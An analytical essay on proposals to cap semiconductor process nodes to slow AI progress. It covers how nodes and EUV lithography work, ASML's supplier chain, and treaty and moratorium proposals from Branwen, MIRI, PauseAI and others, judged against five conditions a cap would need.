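# Capping semiconductor process nodes through control of EUV lithography, chipmaking tools and leading-edge fabs

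## Process nodes, chipmaking tools and what a cap would require

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon with layers of metal wiring on top of transistors, the microscopic switches that do its computing. Chipmakers build chips on round silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Every few years the leading firms introduce a new process node, a generation of manufacturing technology that packs transistors closer together and makes them faster or more energy-efficient. Three manufacturers work at the leading edge, meaning the most advanced nodes in volume production: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. All three depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for their finest patterns, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes those machines.

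Some people who think artificial intelligence is advancing too fast have looked at that short list of companies and proposed a node cap, a rule that would bar every fab in the world from putting into production any process more advanced than a specified one. No government has imposed such a rule. Governments have withheld machines from one country, China, while chipmakers elsewhere kept advancing. Whether governments could use the same few suppliers to hold the whole industry at one node, and for how long, depends first on what a node is and which machines are needed to make chips at that node.

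### Why a node is no longer a length

Node names look like measurements, and they once described dimensions on the chip. TSMC's N3 and N2, for example, are its "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" nodes; a nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article of about 2020, the journalist Samuel K. Moore traces the number to two dimensions: the gate length, or the space between a transistor's two end terminals, and the metal half-pitch, or half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Through the 1970s and 1980s the two were about equal, so one number served for both. Each generation cut them by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled how many fitted on a chip.

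In the mid-1990s gate length and half-pitch stopped matching, because chipmakers shrank the gate faster than everything else. Transistors at the 130-nm node had 70-nm gates. By 2011 gates were longer than the node name implied. Intel's 22-nm node had 26-nm gates, a 40-nm half-pitch and 8-nm fins (the upright slivers of silicon that the gate wraps around). Node names aren't consistent between firms either. WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, rates Intel's 10-nm process as comparable to what other manufacturers sold as 7 nm.

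Engineers have proposed replacements for names like "5 nm". Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's technology roadmap, wanted to list the gate spacing, the wire spacing and the number of stacked transistor layers, so "5 nm" would become G48M36T1. A group of academics and TSMC researchers preferred to list the densities of logic, memory and the connections between them. In their abstract, reprinted in EEJournal's *No More Nanometers*, they call the old gate-length measure "all but obsolete". Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Moore that "there is no single number that can ever capture how good a node is".

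A treaty that forbids "anything below 2 nm" would regulate a label the manufacturer chooses. Its drafters would instead have to specify spacings, densities or transistor designs, as export-control law already tries to do, and then watch for improvements that don't change whatever they specified.

### One layer, from bare film to finished pattern

A chip consists of many patterned layers, and a fab makes each with roughly the same cycle, which ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 breaks into seven steps. A deposition tool first lays a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. The fab then coats the film with photoresist, which reacts to light. The lithography machine, or scanner, projects the pattern from a master copy (the mask) onto the resist, shrinking it on the way, and repeats this across the wafer. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist. An etch tool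 then uses reactive gases to remove the film wherever the resist has left it bare. For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the wafer to change the silicon's electrical properties. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. Finishing a wafer involves hundreds of steps and can take six months.

Fabs also measure wafers during patterning. Before etching, optical instruments check the focus and the overlay, which is how accurately the new pattern sits on the one below. After etching, they check the overlay again and the width of the features. Electron-beam machines look for individual defects, working more slowly than optical instruments but at higher resolution. A line in the wrong place can ruin a chip just as a missing line can, so a fab with good scanners but poor inspection would still have a poor yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

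A fab needs at least four classes of tool: lithography, deposition, etch, and inspection. Lithography gets most of the attention because it determines the smallest feature that one exposure can print. But even for the most advanced chips, chipmakers use EUV only for the most intricate layers and print most layers with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners.

### How fine a scanner can print

The limit comes from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

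$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else in the process, including illumination shape and resist chemistry. ASML puts its physical minimum at 0.25. A manufacturer that wants finer lines can shorten the wavelength, increase the numerical aperture or lower $k_1$ towards that minimum.

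The best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer to raise the numerical aperture. They use 193-nm light and reach an aperture of 1.35. With a $k_1$ of about 0.27:

$$0.27 \times 193 / 1.35 \approx 39 \text{ nm}$$

Environmental Expert's *ASML Veldhoven* catalogue page lists ASML's immersion resolution as 38 nm or less. *Analysis of Lithography Based Approaches In development of Semi Conductors* (2015) gives a resolution of 36 nm when $k_1$ is at its minimum. A single immersion exposure cannot print anything finer, so ASML's specification is already close to the limit.

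EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML's standard EUV scanners have an aperture of 0.33, and the newer High-NA EUV scanners have 0.55. With a $k_1$ of about 0.32 for both:

$$0.32 \times 13.5 / 0.33 \approx 13 \text{ nm} \qquad 0.32 \times 13.5 / 0.55 \approx 8 \text{ nm}$$

Those figures match the resolutions on ASML's *EUV lithography systems* page. The wavelength fell by a factor of 14 but the resolution improved only about threefold, because the mirrors in an EUV scanner collect light over a much narrower angle than an immersion lens does. EUV also operates further above the $k_1$ floor of 0.25 than immersion does. At that floor, the standard machine would reach about 10 nm, so better masks and software can still produce finer patterns on scanners that fabs already own.

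Gargini's "5-nm" node has a wire pitch of 36 nm, or a half-pitch of 18 nm. One EUV exposure can print that, but the smallest half-pitch one immersion exposure can print is about twice as large. (Intel's 22-nm node, with its 40-nm half-pitch, was almost exactly at the immersion limit.) A fab without EUV has to use multiple patterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several rounds of exposure, deposition or etching. The formula limits only a single exposure, and much of the argument over caps and export controls is about the difference between that limit and what a fab can make by repeating exposures.

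### What one node buys

TSMC publishes the gains it claims for each step. The N2 figures come from a 2024 paper by its engineers, whose abstract is on TSMC's *Logic* research page. The figures for its later nodes, A16 and A14, come from the TSMC page on its logic processes, and those for N3E, an improved version of N3, come from another TSMC page.

| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
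|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | logic about 1.6× |
| N3 to N2 | 15% higher | 30% lower | whole chip over 1.15× |
| N2P (a faster N2) to A16 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | whole chip up to 1.10× |
| N2 to A14 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | logic over 1.2× |

A chip designer can take the full speed gain, the full power saving or part of each, but not both columns in full. The two kinds of density also differ. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* explains that TSMC's "chip density" assumes a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits. Memory and analog circuits barely shrink any more. These are the vendor's own figures, and those for A16 and A14 are targets. For N2 against N3E, TSMC has also given a more cautious range of 10 to 15 percent more speed or 25 to 30 percent less power. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC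 begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reports this range and the start of N2 production in the last quarter of 2025.

A chip that uses 30% less power at the same speed does about 1.4 times as much computing per unit of electricity. Two such steps, from N3 to N2 and from N2 to A14, cut the energy per operation to about half (0.7 × 0.7). TSMC plans to produce A14 in 2028. With chip designs otherwise equal, a data centre in 2028 would get perhaps half as much computing per kilowatt-hour under a cap at N3 as it would if TSMC keeps to its plan.

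Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern because, unlike data and algorithms, it is physical, countable and possible to withhold, and very few firms can make it. They include "changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the possible uses of that control, though they disagree among themselves about which uses would be desirable. They also list hardware progress among the things that weaken such control. Each generation of chips makes it cheaper to break a limit on the computing that someone may use to train a model. Advocates of a node cap want to address this by stopping transistors from improving, which should make the cost of a given amount of computing fall more slowly.

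It is harder to say how much a cap would slow the improvement of AI chips. TSMC's figures don't include prices, and if an N2 wafer costs over 15 percent more than an N3 wafer, its transistors are no cheaper and the gain is in lower electricity use. AI chips also improve in ways that a node cap would not restrict, such as better designs, more memory and tighter packaging of several chips together. For this reason, the academics' measure in Moore's article gives memory and connections the same standing as logic.

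### Node caps, denial and volume caps

Proposals and policies in this area restrict different things, and it helps to keep three names apart.

A node cap would stop every chipmaker at the same process node. If governments set it at N2, TSMC would go on making N2 and probably N2P, which keeps the same design rules and runs 5 percent faster, but it would not start making A14 in 2028. A16 would be contested, because its gains come largely from moving the power supply to the back of the wafer, and a cap defined by the spacing of gates and wires might not cover that change. The cap would not limit how many N2 fabs TSMC could build.

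Denial means withholding tools from one country while others keep advancing. For example, a ban on EUV sales to China has been in force since 2019, while ASML sells the same scanners, and now a newer generation, to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Denial can therefore widen the gap between countries without slowing the leaders.

A volume cap limits how many chips or wafers fabs make, whatever the node. If a treaty held the world's output of leading-edge wafers at its 2026 level, TSMC could still move to A14 and fit over 20 percent more logic on each wafer. Under a node cap alone, fabs could still make more wafers, even if no new scanner printed smaller features, because scanners are also getting faster. ASML's current standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, handles 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than the model before it. Someone concerned about the total amount of computing in the world would therefore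 want both caps.

All three rely on the idea of a chokepoint. Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, studies the American and Dutch talks over chipmaking tools in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The study gives three criteria for a chokepoint: it has few substitutes, has high barriers to entry, and is hard to innovate around. IE Insights' *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) finds chokepoints at three stages of the AI chip supply chain: design, dominated by Nvidia; equipment, dominated by ASML; and fabrication, where TSMC makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

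### Five conditions

A chokepoint may be enough for denial, which works if one country falls behind, but not for a cap, which has to hold everywhere, including in the countries that impose it. Five conditions must be met together for a cap to hold, though most of them can be met in part. For example, if a way around the cap costs ten times as much as the blocked route, the cap still slows progress.

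1. The next nodes need the controlled tool or fab. ASML recommends its standard EUV scanner for 2-nm logic and its High-NA scanner for what follows, which might suggest that withholding High-NA machines would freeze the industry at 2 nm. It probably wouldn't. TSMC has said that it will make A16 and A14 without them, using standard EUV and multiple patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Intel, which plans to use High-NA for its 14A node, would suffer more. Further out, Gargini expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029, with density then coming from stacking transistors in tiers. If he is right, scanners become a weaker place to hold the line.

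2. Control reaches installed machines as well as new ones. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and the company means to keep a model from the early 1990s running until at least 2035. It also upgrades scanners in customers' fabs: ASML's *DUV lithography systems* page promises that any machine of its NXT immersion line can reach the latest standard. If ASML stopped all sales tomorrow, TSMC would keep every scanner that now prints N2. A cap would have to bind the fab itself, or else the spare parts, software and engineers that the machines depend on. There is a small precedent in China, where servicing rules forbid ASML to improve the overlay of installed machines or to raise their throughput by more than 1 percent.

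3. The governments with legal control agree, and keep agreeing. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports. The United States reaches foreign toolmakers through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Taiwan and South Korea have jurisdiction over most of the leading fabs. Dylan's interviews with former American and Dutch officials support the view that the Dutch would not have restricted immersion scanners when they did without American pressure, and that was a restriction on somebody else's chipmakers. Under a cap each government would be holding back its own. Agreements also lapse or get traded away: ASML notes that Washington suspended one of its export rules, which would have covered companies half-owned by blacklisted firms, until November 2026 as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

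4. Uncontrolled tools offer no workaround. Immersion scanners are far more widespread than EUV machines, and Nikon of Japan makes them too. At 7 nm, Tom's Hardware puts the price of doing without EUV at up to 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has paid that price and made 7-nm chips. For a cap set at N2 or beyond, the relevant workaround would have to go a good deal further than that, and the question is at what node repeated patterning becomes too slow and wasteful for anyone to bother.

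5. Nobody builds a replacement in the period. EUV took ASML 17 years and over €6 billion of its own research spending, which is a reason to think the monopoly is durable. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because ASML had to find out whether the thing could work at all and a follower already knows that it does. A cap also gives every excluded or frustrated party a motive to try. How demanding this condition is depends on the length of the cap: five years asks far less of it than thirty.

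## Proposals to halt progress in chip fabrication, from 2012 to 2026

In 2012 the essayist Gwern Branwen published *Slowing Moore's Law*, on whether states could deliberately slow the decades-old trend of chips getting cheaper and faster. He wasn't the first to suggest it. A writer named Berglas had already called for a moratorium on faster computers, reasoning that a small team anywhere might finish a dangerous AI, while nobody can build a modern processor in a garage. (Berglas later changed his mind and stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.)

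Branwen's own interest was in brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain as software. He expected emulation to need as much computing power as an AI written from scratch, and possibly far more, so slower hardware progress would make the AI more likely to come first. He asked only whether progress could be slowed, declined to argue that slowing it would be good, and warned that more expensive computing would hurt the poor.

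He argues that changes in the pace of hardware progress affect which software people can build, particularly AI. He also argues that chipmaking is extremely centralised, and that states, though not small groups, have the power to interfere with the few plants that matter. He concludes that states can therefore steer Moore's law.

### Why fabs looked easy to regulate in 2012

For the second step, Branwen cites an industry count of 20 manufacturers at the 130-nm node and only five at 22/20 nm. Each round of increases in the cost of fabs pushed more companies out. A leading fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC's Fab 15 cost more than $9 billion in 2012.

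Branwen thinks the economies of scale in chipmaking are too large for regulation to scatter production among many small fabs. Even if it did, chipmakers learn by producing in quantity, so a scattered industry would have higher costs and slower progress, and the regulator would still get the slowdown. He also doubts that anyone could run a secret fab, given the construction, power and water it needs. He draws a comparison with counterfeit electronics, which mostly come from legitimate factories, some of them running extra shifts, and rarely from hidden workshops. Licensed fabs that quietly improve their processes would probably be a bigger problem for inspectors enforcing a node cap than secret fabs would.

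He also says that Moore's law holding for 60 years does not show it would be hard to stop, because nobody had tried to stop it and governments had spent much of that time subsidising it. If all research ended, he argues, manufacturers could make existing plants somewhat more efficient, but prices would soon level off.

The essay's main case study is the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit the hub of about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Until then the price of storage had been halving roughly every year. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid $0.04 per gigabyte just before the floods and didn't see that price again until September 2013. Branwen had expected prices to fall from their new, higher level at least as fast as before, and predicted that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes in August 2014, but it bought only 33. Backblaze's costs fell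 45 percent in the two years before January 2011 and 26 percent in the two years before January 2017.

The series is striking, but it isn't strong evidence for a cap. The flooded factories were running again within months, so they can't easily explain slow progress five years later. Branwen himself points to mergers that left only three drive makers, and Backblaze wondered whether the shift from desktops to tablets contributed. The case does count against the assumption that an industry quickly returns to its old trend once an interruption ends. Drive engineers kept working throughout, but no burst of improvement followed. If chips behaved the same way, a five-year cap would set the industry back about five years. Otherwise, TSMC might spend the cap perfecting its next nodes in the laboratory, then release them in quick succession.

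### China, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

One objection is that states with fabs would never agree, and that China would go ahead whatever the others did. Branwen mostly conceded the point about China. He took seriously a Chinese chip architect's forecast of parity with Intel around 2031, after which a Western agreement would no longer cover all the leading fabs. He thought China was very unlikely to join, because economic growth was its government's chief mandate, its chip companies would grow powerful enough to protect themselves, and it saw international agreements as part of a system stacked against it. He also thought it felt entitled to do whatever the West had done while developing, as it had argued about carbon emissions. He expected some of these obstacles to weaken by 2040.

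His more hopeful argument comes from nuclear proliferation. Early in the nuclear age, people generally expected the bomb to spread from country to country. Sixty-seven years after Hiroshima, he counted eight nuclear states, and several others had given up their weapons or programmes. Newcomers also tended to build crude bombs, far inferior to the best American or Russian designs. He concludes that the cutting edge of a technology is much easier to suppress than its primitive versions. Regulating Moore's law is a modest aim by comparison, because to defeat the policy a country would have to sustain the doubling that the law describes, not merely own a fab.

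Under nuclear non-proliferation, the nuclear powers promised not to give the bomb to other countries but went on improving their own weapons. That record supports the view that a few suppliers can keep a country behind, which is what the export controls on China attempt. It is much weaker evidence on whether the leaders would hold themselves back. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a closer precedent, because in it the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own underground tests to 150 kilotons.

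### MIRI's draft treaty

That precedent appears in the most detailed proposal so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty article by article and explains the reasoning. The paper comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. It covers fabs because inspectors would have to know where nearly all AI chips are.

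Article VI lets fabs keep making AI chips as long as monitors can follow each chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. If monitors cannot track a fab, it must stop making AI chips until they can. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, may also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and modest growth.

The proposed treaty would let member states keep making chips, although the proposal also considers closing the fabs. Without existing chips and fabs, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But people would lose the benefits of running today's AI models, and states would lose a reason to join, since members may own and make chips while outsiders face a presumption of denial.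 The proposal treats monitoring as workable and concludes that the extra warning time is not clearly worth those losses. If monitoring proved infeasible, its fallback is a ban on all new AI chips.

Under the proposal, sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, but any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment needs the consent of the whole Council. AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a scanner or etch tool can keep producing them for much longer. The concern is that a country could join, buy a full production line and then withdraw.

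The clause covers transfers "within or between Parties", so China could block ASML from selling an EUV scanner to Intel for an American fab that makes AI chips. The United States could likewise continue to block sales to China. Either government could hold up new tools for the whole industry by refusing consent, without first having to win an argument about process nodes.

How often this happened would depend on a definition that the draft leaves to an annex. Article VI controls equipment for AI chips but lets equipment for other advanced chips move freely between members. Scher and colleagues reasonably point out that inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and specialised arithmetic units. But the same scanner can print either kind of chip, depending on the mask, so the annex would have to classify scanners by the fab that uses them or by the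 buyer's promises about their use.

### The research ban in Article VIII

Article VIII comes closest to a node cap. Its list of restricted research includes "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components", along with the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish whatever the treaty's technical body classes as prohibited. Scher and colleagues argue that more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. They also argue that monitoring works only while chipmaking stays complicated and centralised, so they want to stop research into chipmaking methods that nobody could track.

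A further reason to limit research follows from Article VI. The Council's annual limit on AI chips is a volume cap, so without a limit on research it would work less well each time TSMC introduced a new node.

The draft does not settle whether Article VIII would stop TSMC from introducing its A14 node in 2028. The technical body sorts restricted research into "prohibited" and "controlled", and controlled work may continue under supervision. A14 would serve phones as well as AI accelerators, and the stated intent is to restrict research narrowly. But there is a strong case for treating A14 as AI-relevant, because phone makers and Nvidia would buy the same transistors. The most explicit text on the subject therefore leaves officials to decide whether new nodes are allowed, subject to an American and a Chinese veto.

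Enforcement would also be harder than for AI research. The authors estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while the main chip and equipment companies employ roughly a million people in total, though perhaps only a few thousand of those are crucial. They suggest monitoring the companies, since no small group of defectors could build an advanced fab without the rest of the industry.

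Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and neither the Netherlands nor South Korea has a seat on the initial Council. The authors suggest an arrangement for Taiwan modelled on the three-way agreement through which it accepts international nuclear inspections despite being outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They admit that the political will for any of this doesn't yet exist.

### Stopping production altogether

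Earlier in 2025, three of the same authors had described a blunter plan in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). The paper compares several ways to stop AI development, including a Chip Production Moratorium, under which the world would pause production of new AI computing hardware. They expected the amount of such hardware to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so most of the hardware a dangerous AI might need did not exist yet. They also thought that rival governments could easily verify each other's compliance, and that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort.

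Their readiness ratings for each measure help explain the appeal. They rate spotting new fabs and verifiably shutting down existing ones as "high", meaning that there are no technological hurdles. They rate restricting equipment and materials and inspecting running fabs as "medium", and checking that new chips contain built-in control mechanisms as "low".

They think it is easier to confirm that a fab is closed than to confirm that it is complying with a node cap. A closed fab draws little electricity, and satellite images can show that it is idle. A node cap would keep every fab open. Inspectors would have to go inside and take measurements, because a plant making N2 chips would look much the same from above as one making A14 chips.

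The moratorium's effect depends heavily on when it starts. By Barnett and colleagues' growth estimate, governments that waited two years would freeze a stock of chips ten times as large. Software would also keep improving on the remaining chips. Barnett and colleagues write that controls on existing chips and on algorithm research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". A few months later all three co-wrote the MIRI treaty, which bans such research on the ground that limiting only chips or only algorithms lets AI improve through the other. The treaty's notes cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held for five years, a frozen stock of chips would do the work of one 243 times its size ($3^5$). I can't reconcile "decades" with that figure unless the rate drops sharply once researchers stop getting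 new chips to experiment on. That is possible, but Barnett and colleagues would need to show it.

### What the surveys of proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, classified the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two of the eight include export controls on fab equipment, and only those two include caps on chip production. Three include fab inspections, and six include tracking of newly made chips. The survey has no category for limits on process nodes.

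Under their own recommended regime for fabs, monitors would track every AI chip from fabrication to installation, governments would refuse by default to transfer chips and chipmaking tools to outsiders, and any fab that monitors could not track would stop production. They think this would work today, and that if tracking failed, governments could halt production because only a handful of plants and suppliers are involved. They also consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible for now. However, they set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that governments would have to overcome to impose a cap.

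Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably spot a facility that draws 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, but at 1 megawatt the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. They name hardware progress as one of the trends that will make hiding easier, and they leave policies for slowing that progress to future research.

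A node cap would be one such policy, but its effect would depend on where it was set. Most AI chips in 2025 were made on versions of TSMC's 5-nm node, according to MIRI researchers. On TSMC's figures, moving the same design to N3 and then to N2 would cut its power use to about half (0.7 × 0.7). The 10-megawatt facility would then need only 5 megawatts, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect, and a cap at N2 would allow both moves. To preserve today's ability to find data centres, governments would have to cap AI chips at a node that phone makers have already moved beyond.

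### Campaigns against computing power that leave nodes alone

Besides MIRI's proposal, one other includes production caps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training runs above a threshold. The regulatory controls are export controls and production quotas, which amount to a volume cap. The plan also includes limits built into chips and a system for tracing them. Most of its mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, and Koopmanschap also co-wrote the survey above, so these papers are not independent evidence of what is feasible.

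Another co-author works at PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* calls ASML "a fundamental choke point" and claims that its scanners have remote kill switches, so that in some ways the button already exists. But the tasks it lists for governments concern the chips themselves: controllable firmware, a licensing body, a map of where AI chips are, and tamper-proof hardware. It proposes using the supply chain to stop large training runs. The page also notes that the chip company Groq has used a 14-nm process for its AI chips. A limit that covered only leading-edge chips would therefore miss usable AI hardware, which may be why MIRI's treaty counts any chip made at 28 nm or smaller as an "advanced computer chip".

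*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Barnett and colleagues summarise it as relying on licences tied to computing thresholds and on bans on dangerous capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten found that it includes chip registries and usage reports, but no production caps and no controls on fab equipment.

Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers* describes a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt new AI data centres, rather than progress in chip fabrication, until national safeguards exist. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar protections. Congress could pass it without the agreement of the Netherlands, Taiwan or China, but TSMC could keep making better chips for data centres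 in other countries.

### What each proposal would stop

The plans differ most in what they restrict and in how many governments they need.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who has to join | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's regulation of fabs | Progress to new nodes | A world body or the chipmaking states, eventually with China | Governments keep agreeing; nobody builds rival fabs |
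| The moratorium of Barnett and colleagues | All new AI chips | Rival powers together, or one state as a last resort | Control reaches fabs already running; older fabs offer no workaround |
| The treaty of Scher and colleagues | Large training runs; possibly chip volume and new nodes | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Governments keep agreeing; nobody builds a replacement |
| The quotas of Al Ramiah and colleagues | Large training runs, with limits on chip volume | States worldwide | Governments keep agreeing; control reaches existing fabs |
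| PauseAI's pause | Large training runs | States worldwide | Governments keep agreeing; the suppliers stay few |
| The data-centre bill | New data centres in the United States | Congress | None of the five conditions |

None of these plans depends on High-NA scanners, or any other single tool, being essential for the next node, because a government can close a fab or ban research whichever machine would have printed the next chip. Only a plan to stop progress by withholding equipment depends on that. Withholding equipment requires less intrusion into fabs and laboratories, but chipmakers might manage without the missing tool.

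The long plans also make the last condition, that nobody builds a replacement, much harder to meet. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats making AI chips without giant fabs as speculative and notes that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. A replacement would therefore probably not mature during a five-year cap, but it could during MIRI's treaty, which might have to last for decades.

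## The EUV scanner and its single chain of suppliers

A government that wanted to stop new nodes by withholding equipment would look first at the EUV scanner. Its maker, ASML, depends on a single supplier for each of the most important parts. Whether withholding scanners would be enough to hold a cap depends on how hard they are to copy and whether chipmakers need more of them to reach the next few nodes.

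### From tin droplet to wafer

Nearly every material, including glass and air, absorbs light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older scanners use lenses. To produce the light, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin across a chamber. A laser vaporises 50,000 of them every second, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The first laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and the second turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma radiates at the wavelength the scanner needs.

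A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light. An ordinary metal mirror would absorb almost all of it, so the mirrors in an EUV scanner carry dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between films reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce one another if a pair of films is about half a wavelength thick:

$$13.5 / 2 \approx 6.8 \text{ nm}$$

Even a very good stack reflects only about 70 percent of the light. Light from the collector reflects off several mirrors that shape the beam, then hits the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs EUV. A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the resist.

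The usual count for a standard scanner is about ten mirrors plus the mask, which makes eleven reflections:

$$0.7^{11} \approx 0.02$$

If 500 watts of EUV light left the source, about 10 watts would reach the wafer, before subtracting what the mask pattern absorbs. A design with one fewer mirror would deliver 43 percent more light ($1/0.7 \approx 1.43$), and mirror coatings that reflected 65 percent of the light instead of 70 percent would cut the total by more than half.

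Resist needs a fixed dose of light, so a weaker source means a longer exposure and fewer wafers an hour. The first scanners for volume production had sources of about 250 watts, and current ones have roughly double that. Much of the gain in output between generations comes from brighter light. ASML now rates its NXE:3800E at up to 230 wafers an hour.

### One maker for each part

The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. In its annual report, quoted in an essay on longform.social, ASML states that it "would be materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not keep up its production. Hetzner (2021), in *‘Gone too far’*, a profile of ASML for Fortune, describes the mirrors for High-NA scanners as a metre across and accurate enough to place an image on the wafer to within 20 picometres, less than the width of a helium atom. A second supplier would have to learn to polish such surfaces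 and to build instruments precise enough to detect the errors it needs to correct. Its only possible customer would be ASML, which owns nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, so the newcomer could spend years on development and still not win an order.

Trumpf, another German company, makes the laser that hits the tin. The laser may be the easiest main part to duplicate, because factories have long used powerful carbon-dioxide lasers to cut steel. The hard part is making it reliable enough to hit 50,000 small moving targets a second, twice each, for months on end.

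An ASML division in San Diego, formerly the American firm Cymer, makes the light source. The source explodes tin next to a precision mirror called the collector, and the debris coats the mirror so that it reflects less light. ASML's engineers have learnt to control this partly by running hundreds of sources in working fabs. A competitor could read the patents but would lack that operating experience.

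ASML then has to make everything work together in scanners that contain over 100,000 parts. The company has 5,100 suppliers in all. Jacobs writes in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that each machine takes months to assemble and that a single missing component can delay the final stage. A rival that matched Zeiss's mirrors would still lack the light source, the laser and the moving stages that carry the mask and wafer.

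This chain crosses three jurisdictions. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that export control is a national power under EU law, so the Dutch government, not Brussels, decides on licences for finished scanners. Germany has the same power over exports by Zeiss and Trumpf. The United States has authority over the San Diego plant and can extend its controls to the rest of the chain through its foreign direct product rule.

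Any one of the three governments could therefore stop new scanners, at least until somebody replaced the missing part. A halt in sales would be easier to maintain than most international agreements because it would survive even if two of the three lost interest. But the Netherlands and Germany seem unlikely to use this power against Washington's wishes. The Dutch have restricted ASML only under American pressure, and Casteels notes that the Netherlands depends on American markets and components far more than the United States depends on Dutch consent. In practice, the United States is the government most able to impose or end a halt.

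### How ASML ended up alone

The monopoly began as an American research project. In 1997 Intel led a group of chipmakers in founding the EUV LLC, a consortium that paid three US national laboratories to develop the technology. The consortium needed a company to turn the research into machines. The largest lithography firms were Nikon and Canon of Japan, and American officials did not want to give them the results of work at government laboratories. They accepted ASML instead, on the understanding that it would do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the main remaining American lithography company.

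Nikon and Canon worked on EUV separately for some years, and Nikon built trial machines, but both gave up before reaching a commercial product. ASML had hoped to deliver its first machines to Intel in 2005, according to Hetzner, but then faced about a decade of delays that the company calls the "Dark Ages of EUV". The light source was the biggest problem. Only 2 percent of the light reached the wafer, so early sources could expose only a handful of wafers an hour. In 2012 ASML's largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in the company and helped fund its research. ASML bought Cymer the following year to take charge of the light source.

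By 2019 ASML was selling EUV scanners for volume production and had no competitor. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told Hetzner that ASML had "stepped into that aggressively; others didn't". A rival would have needed the same research base and customers willing to pay for another company's failed attempts, but those customers had already put their money into ASML.

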